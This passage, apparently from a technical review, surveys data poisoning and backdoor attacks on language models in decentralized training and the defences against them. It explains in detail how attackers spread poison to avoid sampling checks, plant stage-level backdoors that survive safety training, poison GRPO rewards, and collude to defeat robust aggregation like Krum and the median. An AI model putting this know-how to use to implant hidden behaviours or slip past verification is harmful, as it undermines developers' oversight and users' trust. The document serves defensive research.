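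Souly and colleagues also tested whether anything besides the number of poisoned examples mattered. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more of them when many fell into the same batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If they are right, spreading the poisoned documents out helps the attacker, and it is also the best way to hide them.

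The pattern held in fine-tuning, where a finished model receives further training on a small set of examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attacker needed. The result was similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

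None of this shows that 250 documents are enough to compromise a finished product. Gibberish is easy to learn, and a backdoor that makes a model act harmfully in a particular situation may need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Clean training after the last poisoned example also weakened the German backdoor, which suggests to a coordinator that poison late in a run is more dangerous than poison early on. The rate of weakening differed across the three mixtures that Souly and colleagues followed, and they decline to draw a rule from so few cases. The largest gap is that they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They describe the earlier evidence on that question as inconclusive.

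### Poisoned data compared with false gradients

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain conditions, a worker who can only choose their training data can do the same harm as one who can send any gradient.

Their setting is a form of federated learning in which each user n has a dataset Dₙ and a personal model θₙ, and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimizes the total

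Σ L(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ),

where L is the loss of a personal model on its user's data and R is a penalty for the distance between that model and the global one. Users report the gradient of their own penalty, and the server adds these gradients up to adjust ρ.

Theorem 1 concerns an attacker who wants the global model to end up at some target. It states that the attacker can reach the target by sending false gradients if and only if, for any margin of error, there is a dataset that brings the global model within that margin of the target. The conditions are:

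- The loss functions are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys for training to get stuck in.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data will end up with their preferred personal model, whatever the others do. (The technical name for this is local PAC* learning.)
- The step size of training is constant, and the penalty is one of a few standard kinds.
- The false gradients settle down to a fixed value over time.

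A model with one weight shows how the proof works. Let the penalty be the squared distance between the shared model ρ and a user's personal model θ, (ρ − θ)², and let nine honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1. The attacker wants ρ to be 0. At ρ = 0, each honest gradient is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, or −18 in total, so the attacker has to keep sending +18 to hold the shared model there. An honest user whose personal model was −9 would send exactly that, since 2 × (0 + 9) = +18. The attacker therefore only needs to generate enough data that fits a model of −9. Training on that data will produce a personal model of −9, and the unmodified software will compute the harmful gradient from it.

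In the same example, a simple protection is to make the penalty the plain distance instead of its square. Every user then pulls on the global model with the same maximum force, so nine honest users outweigh one attacker wherever the attacker's model is. Farhadkhani and colleagues tried both penalties when training a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest users and one attacker, who wanted every digit labelled as the next one up. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty but failed with the plain distance.

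The theorem doesn't cover language model training. According to the paper, deep networks generally fail the condition about preferred models, because different sets of weights can compute the same function (swapping two neurons, for instance, leaves the function unchanged). The theorem applies when the attacker only wants to influence the last layer and all the others are fixed. The theorem also gives no useful limit on how much data the attacker needs.

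Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned images with false gradients as attacks on neural networks that classify small photographs. They started with a harmful gradient and searched for images whose correctly computed gradient came as close to it as possible. With as few as 1 percent of such images in the training data, they could reduce a classifier to guessing. Poisoned images were less effective than false gradients overall, as one would expect, since a 32-by-32 colour image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while a gradient has one for every weight in the model.

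Their attacker, however, has the unusual ability to see the current weights and make new images at every step. Somebody who edits web pages a year in advance can't do this, but a worker in a data-parallel run can, because it receives the weights in every round. So where workers bring their own data, a threat model should allow for poisoned data that changes as the model does.

Two later theoretical results disagree, at first sight, about how much the distinction matters. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether it is excessive to defend against arbitrary gradients when the real threat is bad data. They found that it isn't. For a class of fairly well-behaved loss functions, robust aggregation limits the damage from arbitrary gradients to a level that no method could improve on even if attackers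 could only poison their data. The unavoidable error is proportional to

(f/n) × ζ² + (b/m) × σ².

Here f of the n workers have entirely poisoned data, and b of the m examples at every other worker are poisoned. ζ² measures how much the honest workers' data differs between workers, and σ² measures how much gradients vary between examples. The first term describes malicious workers, and the second fits poisoned data from the open web.

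In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied performance on new data instead of the training data, and found that arbitrary gradients can do more harm than poisoned data. They measured how far the finished model can shift when one honest training example changes. With 15 workers, 5 of them malicious, arbitrary gradients can do about twice as much harm as the worst poisoned data, ignoring constant factors. With 7 malicious workers, the factor is about 3. A worker who sends arbitrary gradients can watch the others and react, whereas a poisoner in this comparison has to choose a dataset before training starts, and their gradients remain real gradients of a smooth function. The proof covers convex losses and runs where at least a third of the workers are malicious. Simulations suggest the same pattern below a third.

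These bounds help little against backdoors because they measure average performance. For the 250 documents, b/m in the 2024 formula is 0.0000025, so the predicted damage is close to zero. That prediction is probably correct for average performance, since the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned wrote normal text unless the trigger was present.

### Poison at several stages of later training

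After pretraining, a developer usually trains a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs directly, while the older method, PPO, first trains a separate reward model on them and then uses it to score the language model's answers. The data for each step may come from a different supplier.

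Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when an attacker can poison more than one of these datasets. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger sentence. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusals. Poisoning 90 of them (2 percent) produced harmful answers to more than 90 percent of the requests with the trigger.

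Clean preference training then brought that figure down to almost zero, but the backdoor was only dormant, so the result is less reassuring than it looks on the question that Souly and colleagues left open. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4 percent of the refusals had no effect by the end of clean DPO, while poisoning 1.5 percent of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8 percent. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the pairs, the success rate reached 100 percent. The contrast was sharper with PPO, where poisoning either dataset alone was not enough but poisoning both worked in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because someone testing each stage separately would have found little to worry about.

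The budgets are only roughly comparable because the percentages refer to different datasets, so 1.5 percent divided between two stages isn't the same number of examples as 1.5 percent in one. Half a percent of the refusals is only 22 or 23 examples. The effect also depends on a shared trigger. When two independent attackers used different triggers, the effects of their poison didn't noticeably add up, and with both triggers in the prompt the later attack dominated. The order of the stages also matters. A clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO suppressed the backdoor so much that PPO couldn't restore it.

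Sanderson and colleagues assumed that one trusted party does all the computing. Their results still apply when a coordinator takes fine-tuning examples from one group of contributors and preference pairs from another, and has only checked the effects of each set separately.

### Why one reward reinforces a whole answer

In shared reinforcement learning, the workers' answers are the training data. INTELLECT-2 and similar runs use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the format and the result are correct and 0 if not. The training program then computes

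advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

It makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose three of the twelve answers in a group for an arithmetic problem come from an attacker. The attacker's answers are all correct, but each begins with an irrelevant slogan. Three of the nine honest answers are also correct. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The slogan receives +1 all three times it appears, while the ordinary openings receive +1 three times and −1 six times, so the model learns to associate the slogan with success. The effect is even stronger on hard questions. If only the attacker's three answers were correct, their advantage would be 1.73.

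Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, used this weakness to create the first published attacks on decentralized GRPO. Blagoev and Ersoy work at Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized training systems. In the paper's setup, every participant receives everyone's answers and trains its own copy of the model. Most experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and four participants, one of whom was malicious and supplied a quarter of the answers. Each experiment ran for 100 rounds and was repeated five times.

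They tested four unwanted behaviours and two defences. In the first defence, a token check, each honest participant runs an incoming answer through its own model and rejects it if any token falls outside the 50 most likely at that point. The second defence has a separate 14-billion-parameter model judge each answer, and sets the reward to zero if the judge finds something malicious.

| Behaviour the attacker taught | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge |
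|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant phrase | In almost all answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Claiming that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Stopped it only after about 50 rounds |
| Importing the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

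The library is the most worrying of the four for a real product. Its code can be harmless during training, and its owner can change it once people are using the model.

The token check missed the false sum because a small model already gives "5" a reasonable chance after "2 + 2 =". Neither defence stopped the long answers, and it's hard to see how either could have. The attacker asks the current model the same question many times and submits the longest correct answer. That answer contains nothing malicious, and the model did write it. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting answer length for each kind of task, which would cap the damage but also cut off honest answers to difficult problems.

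In a separate test, the judge accepted fewer than 4 percent of the poisoned answers but also rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Its performance depended on details that a coordinator might not think to test. When it didn't write out its reasoning before the verdict, it accepted 86 percent of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37 percent of them, apparently because it concentrated on the mathematics. Blagoev and colleagues conclude that a 14-billion-parameter judge is enough whatever the size of the model being trained, but their evidence comes from grade-school problems, and a judge has to be able to follow the solutions it reads. They also didn't test attackers who know about the defences, and they mention that such an attacker might write text to manipulate the judge.

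How the coordinator divides the work affects how many attackers the training can tolerate. If every participant contributes a few answers to each question, an attacker with a very small share fails because honest answers dominate each question's group. If participants answer different questions, an attacker supplies every answer in a group and so controls what each answer is compared with. In this arrangement, the false-sum attack lost little strength as the malicious share fell. Workers in INTELLECT-2 reported advantages as well as rewards, which suggests that each worker supplied whole groups.

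Hiding the correct answers from participants doesn't help much. Blagoev and colleagues tested two attacks in which the attacker generated several solutions and treated the most common answer as correct, and both attacks still worked.

### Checking that the agreed model wrote an answer

INTELLECT-2's main protection against false submissions is the fingerprint mentioned earlier, TOPLOC. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (*TOPLOC*, 2025) designed it for customers who pay a company to run a particular model and want to know that the company hasn't substituted a cheaper one. A cryptographic proof could also show this, but the researchers calculate that an existing system would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

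To make the fingerprint, the worker's software records the 128 largest activations of the last layer, with their positions, once every 32 tokens while the model writes. It stores each set in 258 bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through those points, so an answer of 10,000 tokens needs about 80 kilobytes. The verifier runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model, recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. The model has to write one token at a time, but the verifier can process all the tokens at once, so Jaghouar and colleagues put checking at up to 100 times faster than writing.

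The comparison allows for rounding differences between machines, and the method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In a test on 2,000 queries, the exponent (the part of a stored number that sets its rough size) matched exactly for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096. In Ong and colleagues' tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

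But a valid fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A worker can write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model and submit a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues' verifier therefore also checks the probabilities that the model gives to the submitted tokens. If a smaller model wrote the text, the large model gives an unusual number of its tokens very low probabilities, which form a second cluster near zero.

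This should catch a cheat who saves computation on whole answers, but it seems less suited to the attacks in *Hail to the Thief*. A five-word slogan in an answer of several hundred words would add very little to a cluster near zero, and the false sum would add even less. The long answers come from the agreed model and would pass by definition. INTELLECT-2's rule on where an answer may end doesn't help here, because it only catches answers that are too short.

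A stricter check could accept only one answer to each question if the coordinator fixed the random numbers used to generate answers and every machine computed identically to the last bit. The attacker could then no longer pick the longest of many attempts, and Blagoev and colleagues point out that another participant could confirm the answer exactly. Blagoev and colleagues didn't build this check, which would require identical computation on many kinds of hardware. TOPLOC's tolerances were meant to make that unnecessary.

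### Matching the countermeasure to the source of the data

| Countermeasure | Where it fits | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the data and repeating some of the work | The coordinator supplies the text | Workers replacing or adding text | Poison in the coordinator's own collection |
| Proofs of which data a worker used | Workers supply the text | Changing the data during training or denying its use | Poison that was there from the start |
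| Filtering before training | The coordinator can read the text, including text from the open web | Recognizably harmful documents | Documents that look ordinary |
| TOPLOC and checks on token probabilities | Workers supply a model's answers | Answers from another model | Harmful answers that the agreed model could have written |

Assigning data only works if someone checks that workers used it, but checking a small random sample may be enough. In the earlier example, a malicious worker hid 250 documents in 250 of its 781 updates. Suppose the coordinator repeats 1 percent of updates, chosen at random, on the text it assigned. The chance of missing all 250 is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8 percent. This assumes that the repeated computation is exact enough to reveal one extra document in a thousand, which may be hard when machines round differently. The attacker could also pack 25 documents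 into each of ten updates, which would cut the chance of detection from about 92 percent to about 10 percent. But the poison would then make up 2.5 percent of those updates instead of 0.1 percent, so it would be easier to notice, and if the Pythia experiments are a guide, the attacker might need more of it.

INTELLECT-2's verifiers can rerun the formula that assigns questions to check whether a worker answered the ones it was assigned. This hinders attacks like the false sum, which needs problems where 2 + 2 naturally comes up, but not the insertion of a slogan, which can go in the answer to any question.

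When the data is private, a worker can commit to it in advance by publishing a short code computed from the whole dataset. If the data later changed, it would no longer match the code. The worker can then supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the training used the committed data without revealing it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model's weights. It reports that proving one training step on 2,048 tokens takes 17 to 31 seconds, and checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. At 17 seconds per step, a single machine would need about 26 years to prove the steps for 100 billion tokens, and pretraining changes all the weights, so for now the method suits small fine-tuning jobs.

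With commitments of this sort, a worker who could otherwise send anything can only poison a fixed dataset. The results of Boudou and colleagues indicate that this is a real reduction in the worker's power, and the worker can no longer adjust the poison at every step. They also say that such proofs do nothing about the poison itself, and recommend combining them with robust aggregation. If someone discovers the backdoor later, the coordinator also has a record of whose data to suspect.

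Filtering is the only one of these countermeasures that checks the content of the text, and it does little harm if it discards some ordinary documents by mistake. If a filter wrongly discards one ordinary document in a thousand, a run on 100 million documents loses about 100,000 of them, which hardly matters. If a filter removed 99 percent of the poisoned documents, an attacker would have to supply 25,000 to get 250 through, and those 25,000 would make up more than 3 percent of one worker's share in the earlier example.

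That calculation assumes the attacker can't test documents against the filter before submitting them. An attacker with a copy of the filter can rewrite each document until it passes. A filter could easily remove the gibberish used in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but it would struggle to catch a page of working code that uses the wrong library. They also cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a response to a chosen prompt without including either in the training text, so a search for the trigger or the unwanted behaviour would find nothing.

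## Backdoors planted through one stage of the model

A data filter can't stop a participant who plants a backdoor without adding any data. In a pipeline, a participant who runs a middle stage controls that stage's weights, which can become part of the finished model. They don't choose the training text or see what the finished model writes, though they can reconstruct training text from activations, as *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes.

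Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that controlling one stage can be enough to plant a backdoor. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages, with one worker per stage, and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker, who owned the second stage, wanted the model to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker prepared a backdoored version of the stage in advance from the public base model, then gradually moved the stage's weights towards it during the run.

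A separate model then judged whether the answers to harmful requests were safe. The trigger cut the share of safe answers from 80 percent to 6 percent. Without it, the backdoored model behaved much like one fine-tuned without an attack, according to Gensyn. About 20 percent of the unattacked model's answers were also unsafe, which Ersoy and colleagues think may be a side effect of fine-tuning. The loss on finance conversations outside the training data hardly changed.

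The backdoor also survived safety training (further training on safe answers) and still worked on more than 60 percent of the harmful requests. When the attacker made the whole change at once instead, the loss jumped visibly and the safety training erased the backdoor. The safety training was fairly gentle, though. It ran for 500 steps, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was a tenth of the one used in the fine-tuning. Longer or stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor.

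The attacker needs to know the base model and which layers their stage contains. Fine-tuning a public model reveals the base model, and an attacker who doesn't know which layers they will get can prepare a version of the attack for every possible stage. Pretraining from random weights is different because there is no finished model to prepare the attack on, and a worker with a middle stage sees only its own layers. The attack might still work late in pretraining if the coordinator publishes checkpoints of the whole model.

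### Why the loss gives no warning

A coordinator measures the loss on ordinary text, which almost never contains the trigger. Suppose a backdoor raises the loss by 4 on every text with the trigger. For the average to rise by even 0.01, at least one text in 400 would need to contain it, and an attacker will choose a much rarer trigger.

Proofs of convergence have the same blind spot. Theorem 3.1 of the SENTINEL paper places the end of training near a stationary point, but a model can sit exactly on one and still have a backdoor. Take a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is

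a + b × t,

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The correct output is always 1. No training text contains the trigger, so the loss is (a − 1)², and its gradient is 2(a − 1) for a and zero for b. Training brings a to 1 and leaves b wherever it was. If b is 0, the model is also correct when the trigger appears. If an attacker has set b to −5, the model outputs −4 on the trigger, yet its loss on the training text is zero, the lowest possible. So even a theorem that guaranteed the best possible loss would not rule out a backdoor.

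The example also suggests that honest training can fail to remove a backdoor because nothing in the training text pushes b back towards zero. But in real networks, the weights that respond to a trigger also affect other outputs, so ordinary training can weaken a backdoor by accident, as it did with the German backdoor in the Pythia experiments.

### What the experiment leaves open

With one worker per stage, any change the attacker made to the second stage's weights became part of the model. How much replicas would change this depends on what they exchange. In SENTINEL's grid, replicas average their parameter gradients. A worker that secretly alters its own copy of the weights disturbs the signals in its row, but the altered copy enters the final model only if the coordinator happens to collect the weights from that worker. To reach the other replicas, the attacker has to put the change into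 the gradient, and averaging over eight workers then divides it by eight. In Agora, replicas average some of their weights directly, so an altered copy does spread, though diluted. The attacker could make up for the dilution with a larger or longer-lasting change.

With robust aggregation, the attacker would have to keep each change within the ordinary scatter of honest gradients. Such small changes may still be enough, because honest errors mostly cancel over time while changes in a consistent direction add up. If the random error in the combined gradient is about 1 unit per step, it accumulates to roughly 100 units after 10,000 steps. An attacker who shifts the combined gradient by only 0.1 units per step, always in the same direction, would add a shift of 1,000 units over the same period. Honest training may counteract this shift, so the backdoor would not necessarily succeed.

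The existing tests of SENTINEL combined with robust aggregation don't measure how well the aggregation protects the weights, because the attackers falsified the signals between stages and didn't tamper with the averaging. In these tests, Dolatabadi and colleagues used two standard aggregation methods, and the model finished with a loss of 3.873 with Krum and 3.883 with Bulyan, compared with 3.827 under ordinary averaging.

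SENTINEL could not have worked in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, because the baseline for the second stage would have come entirely from the attacker. With replicas, it would have honest signals to compare against, but it would probably still miss a gradual backdoor. On ordinary text, the altered stage behaves almost like an honest one, and the verifier has to tolerate larger differences, such as those between a recipe and a piece of code. If the trigger never appears during training, the activations that the backdoor changes most never reach the verifier. Gensyn goes further and warns that learning-based verification "may not provide any security". Both claims are predictions, since nobody has reported running this attack against SENTINEL.

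A single set of runs could answer most of this. Each stage would have eight replicas, and one worker in a middle stage would be malicious. The attacker should know which defence is running. The runs would compare ordinary averaging, robust aggregation, SENTINEL, and robust aggregation combined with SENTINEL. They would measure how often the trigger works on the finished model, along with the loss and the number of bans.

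How much of the model the attacker controls probably also matters. One stage held a quarter of the layers in the experiment, but would hold a seventh in Agora and a sixteenth in SENTINEL's grid, which leaves less room to store the unwanted behaviour. Splitting the same model into 4, 8 and 16 stages, and moving the attacker along the pipeline, would show how quickly the attack weakens.

Ersoy and colleagues also describe their result as independent of the training domain, although they tested only finance. The claim is plausible because the attacker prepares the backdoor without using the finance data. Repeating the test on medical text or computer code would check it, and testing a larger model would show whether the result depends on size. A much longer run would also be useful, because theirs lasted 750 steps, which gave honest training little time to weaken the backdoor.

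### Comparing the weights of replicas

When replicas should hold identical weights, the coordinator can ask each worker for a short code computed from its weights. Any worker whose code differs has made an error or cheated. This check adds very little overhead, but it is less precise in a system like Agora, where honest workers' weights drift apart between averages. The coordinator must then decide how much difference to allow, as SENTINEL does with activations.

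A dishonest worker can report the code for the correct weights but compute with different ones. The comparison also has to happen before any averaging, because averaging spreads a change to every replica, so the copies agree again. For the same reason, a trusted pipeline kept running after SENTINEL's warm-up isn't a clean reference for the whole run. If its workers accept every average, they will accept the backdoor too.

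### Recomputing a sample of the updates

A verifier can also repeat a worker's update and compare the resulting weights, which leaves the attacker much less room than a statistical check.

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to check a trainer who holds a whole language model and might secretly use poisoned data. The verifier reruns a training step but updates only the last layers, which react strongly to poisoned examples. This was up to three times faster than the original step. In most of the four models tested, the check detected poisoning when it affected 10 percent of a batch, and including a few more layers made it more sensitive. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the method assumes that the trainer and the verifier have identical hardware. It also became less reliable when the verifier checked several steps at once.

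The shortcut doesn't suit a pipeline. If an attacker alters only a middle stage after a training step, that step's update to the last layers stays the same, so the comparison would miss the change and the next check would start from the altered weights. The verifier has to recompute the suspect's own stage. This takes only one worker's share of the computation, but the verifier needs every activation and activation gradient that went into the update. It must also confirm that each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Otherwise, a worker could compute every update honestly and change its weights between updates.

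As with poisoned documents, checking a sample works best against an attacker who interferes often. If the verifier checks 10 percent of updates and notices 90 percent of the false ones it checks, an attacker who falsifies 20 updates has a 15 percent chance of never being caught, and one who falsifies 50 has less than a 1 percent chance. Fewer and larger changes would improve those odds, but the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues suggests that a large change shows up in the loss. Sampling and loss monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone. (A worker may also dispute the verifier's result, and then somebody has to settle who is right.)

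### Moving workers between stages

If the coordinator regularly reassigns workers to random stages, an attacker has less time to plant a backdoor in any one stage. Honest workers then take over that stage, and their training may weaken the backdoor.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) tests a related scheme in which the coordinator picks one trainer at random for each step, and that trainer updates the whole model. The simulation had 100 trainers, half of them malicious, working on a small image classifier. With a single malicious trainer doing all the work, the backdoor succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. Random selection alone brought this down only to 99.5 percent. When the coordinator also checked 10 percent of the steps and chose trainers less often after catching them, the figure fell to 7.2 percent, and training took about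 3 percent longer.

Their mathematics shows why random selection does so little. In the image classifier, two malicious steps were enough to install the backdoor, and it took 28 honest steps in a row to remove it. Suppose only one trainer in ten is malicious. A run of n honest steps in a row takes on average

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.9ⁿ)

steps to occur, which is about 181 for n = 28. If a single malicious step can then restore the backdoor, the attacker waits only about 10 steps for the next chance. The backdoor is active for 181 of every 191 steps, or 95 percent of the time. If the attacker instead needs two malicious steps in a row, the wait is 100 steps and the figure is 64 percent. Both are far too high for a coordinator to rely on rotation without checks.

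The scheme also requires that trainers not know when training will end, because an attacker who knows can wait until the last few steps to attack. The end point is hard to keep secret in an open run whose progress everyone can follow. A coordinator could do the final part of training on its own machines, but nobody has established how much honest training a language model would need.

Rotating workers through a pipeline has other drawbacks. If Pluralis-8B were split into seven equal stages, each would have about 1.2 billion parameters, or 2.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A worker with a 60 megabit-per-second connection would take more than five minutes to download its new stage. A worker that passes through every stage also collects a copy of the whole model, which matters if the coordinator wants to keep the model private. The attacker can also prepare a backdoor for each stage in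 advance.

### Searching the finished model for triggers

The coordinator can also examine the model after training, without knowing who took part. The difficulty is that the trigger could be almost anything.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce some of them. It then looks for fragments that make the model ignore the rest of the prompt or give an unusually predictable answer. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

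According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The backdoors in the poisoned models produced a fixed response, and Microsoft reports more difficulty with backdoors whose output varies. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted does vary, giving a different harmful answer to each request. It is also unclear how much of the attacker's examples a model would memorize if only one of its stages had been trained on them.

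*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on memorization. A clean model is trained to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, so the two models still differ on prompts close to the trigger. The method suits decentralized fine-tuning well because the coordinator already has a closely related clean model, the one the run started from.

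Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rankings for two Llama 2 models with a secret phrase that unlocked harmful answers, much like the backdoor from the pipeline experiment, scored 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The ranking for a model that reacted to a single artificial string scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method needs test prompts that are related in some way to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few such groups, which they would expect any large collection to contain, but a coordinator with a smaller or narrower collection might have none.

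Neither method guarantees that a model is clean. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that are activated by fragments spread over a whole conversation, or by fine-tuning the model, rather than by a phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors in models that operate other software, where the trigger causes a hidden command while the user receives the usual reply. Testers have to record the commands as well as the text to catch these.

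## Workers who cooperate or hold several identities

Most of the attacks on data and weights described so far need only one malicious participant. Robust aggregation and SENTINEL are harder for a single worker to fool, because they compare each worker with the others at the same stage or in the same round. Collusion, in which malicious workers coordinate, gives them several advantages in that comparison.

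Cooperating workers know more than a lone worker about what honest signals look like. Both defences tolerate some ordinary variation, and an attacker who wants to stay within it has to know how much is tolerated. Ten cooperating workers can estimate the average and spread from ten gradients, while a lone worker has only its own. In a pipeline, they can also share information across stages. A worker at stage 6 receives the activations stage 5 sends, so it can tell an accomplice at stage 5 what normal ones look like.

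Malicious workers who cooperate can also agree on what to send. If four workers each push a weight up or down by one unit at random, the total push is typically about two units, but if they all push the same way it is four. They can also agree to attack all at once or in turns. If they can choose their positions, they can gather at one stage. Four malicious workers scattered over SENTINEL's 128-worker grid are a small minority at every stage, but if all four are at the same stage, they make up half of that stage's workers.

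*Communication with Adversarial Users* (2026), a theoretical study of computing an answer from reports by people who may be lying, describes a similar difference between lone and colluding liars. The receiver can often expose a lone liar by comparing reports in pairs, but colluding liars know more and can make their reports match.

### Two attacks on robust aggregation

Two papers from 2019 showed how much cooperation among malicious workers matters for robust aggregation. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) points out that in both papers' attacks, every malicious worker sends the same vector, which is an estimate of the true gradient plus a chosen shift.

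In the attack described in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), malicious workers make only small changes to the values they submit. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must make large changes to do harm, and had often assumed that the attacker knew everyone's data. This attack doesn't require that knowledge, because the malicious workers can estimate the spread of honest values from their own.

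In one example from Baruch and colleagues, 24 of 50 workers are malicious. To control the median, the attackers need two honest workers whose values are more extreme than theirs, so that the malicious value ends up in the middle. Baruch and colleagues calculate that the attackers can move 1.75 standard deviations from the mean and still have two honest workers beyond them "with high probability". That looks too optimistic, because if the 26 honest values follow a normal distribution, two or more of them lie that far out on the chosen side only about 28 percent of the time. The attack still works when fewer honest values lie beyond the malicious one, because the median then falls at or next to the most extreme honest values, which is usually more than one standard deviation from the mean. The attackers can repeat this for every weight in every round.

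The attack cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50 percent when a fifth of the workers were corrupt. The same share of corrupt workers was enough to plant backdoors in two image classifiers without lowering their accuracy.

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* works only if honest gradients differ enough from one another, as the published abstract states. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, played devil's advocate and asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail outside their own assumptions. The objection is fair to the defences' inventors but offers little reassurance to a coordinator, who can't choose how much honest gradients vary.

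*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) considers the direction of the combined gradient instead of its size. The theorems behind the older methods limit the distance between the combined gradient and the true one, but when the true gradient is small, a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way. In the paper's example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model takes a step in the wrong direction even though most workers are honest. The median was safe in the earlier example because the honest values, which ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, all had the same sign.

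Xie and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the true gradient is small enough compared with the noise. With 25 workers, 12 of them malicious, the threshold for each weight is about 0.29 standard deviations of the noise. True gradients shrink near the end of training while the noise remains, so the median becomes less reliable.

Their attack on Krum shows even more clearly how attackers can gain by coordinating. Krum adds up each gradient's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the gradient with the lowest total, on the assumption that honest gradients lie close together. With 25 workers, 11 of them malicious, it counts 12 neighbours. If all the attackers send the same vector, each has ten neighbours at a distance of zero, and only two honest neighbours add to its total. An honest gradient has no exact copies, so all 12 of its neighbours add to its total. The malicious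 vector can therefore have the lowest total, in which case Krum selects it.

In tests on image classification, 12 malicious workers out of 25 broke the median and 11 broke Krum. These are the largest numbers that the two methods are supposed to tolerate, so the tests don't show how a much smaller group would fare. The results of Baruch and colleagues are more worrying because only a fifth of the workers were malicious.

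### What later methods fixed

Both attacks stay within the spread of honest gradients to avoid detection, so later methods try to reduce that spread. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026) review two of these methods, momentum and variance reduction, in *Bant*. With momentum, each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. If the average gives 0.9 of the weight to the past and 0.1 to the new gradient, independent noise shrinks by a factor of about 4.4, so attackers can deviate much less without standing out. Researchers combined momentum with clipping, which limits how much any one worker can change the result. Variance reduction also removes noise from the gradients, but Molodtsov and colleagues say it converges only moderately well in deep learning and tends to overfit.

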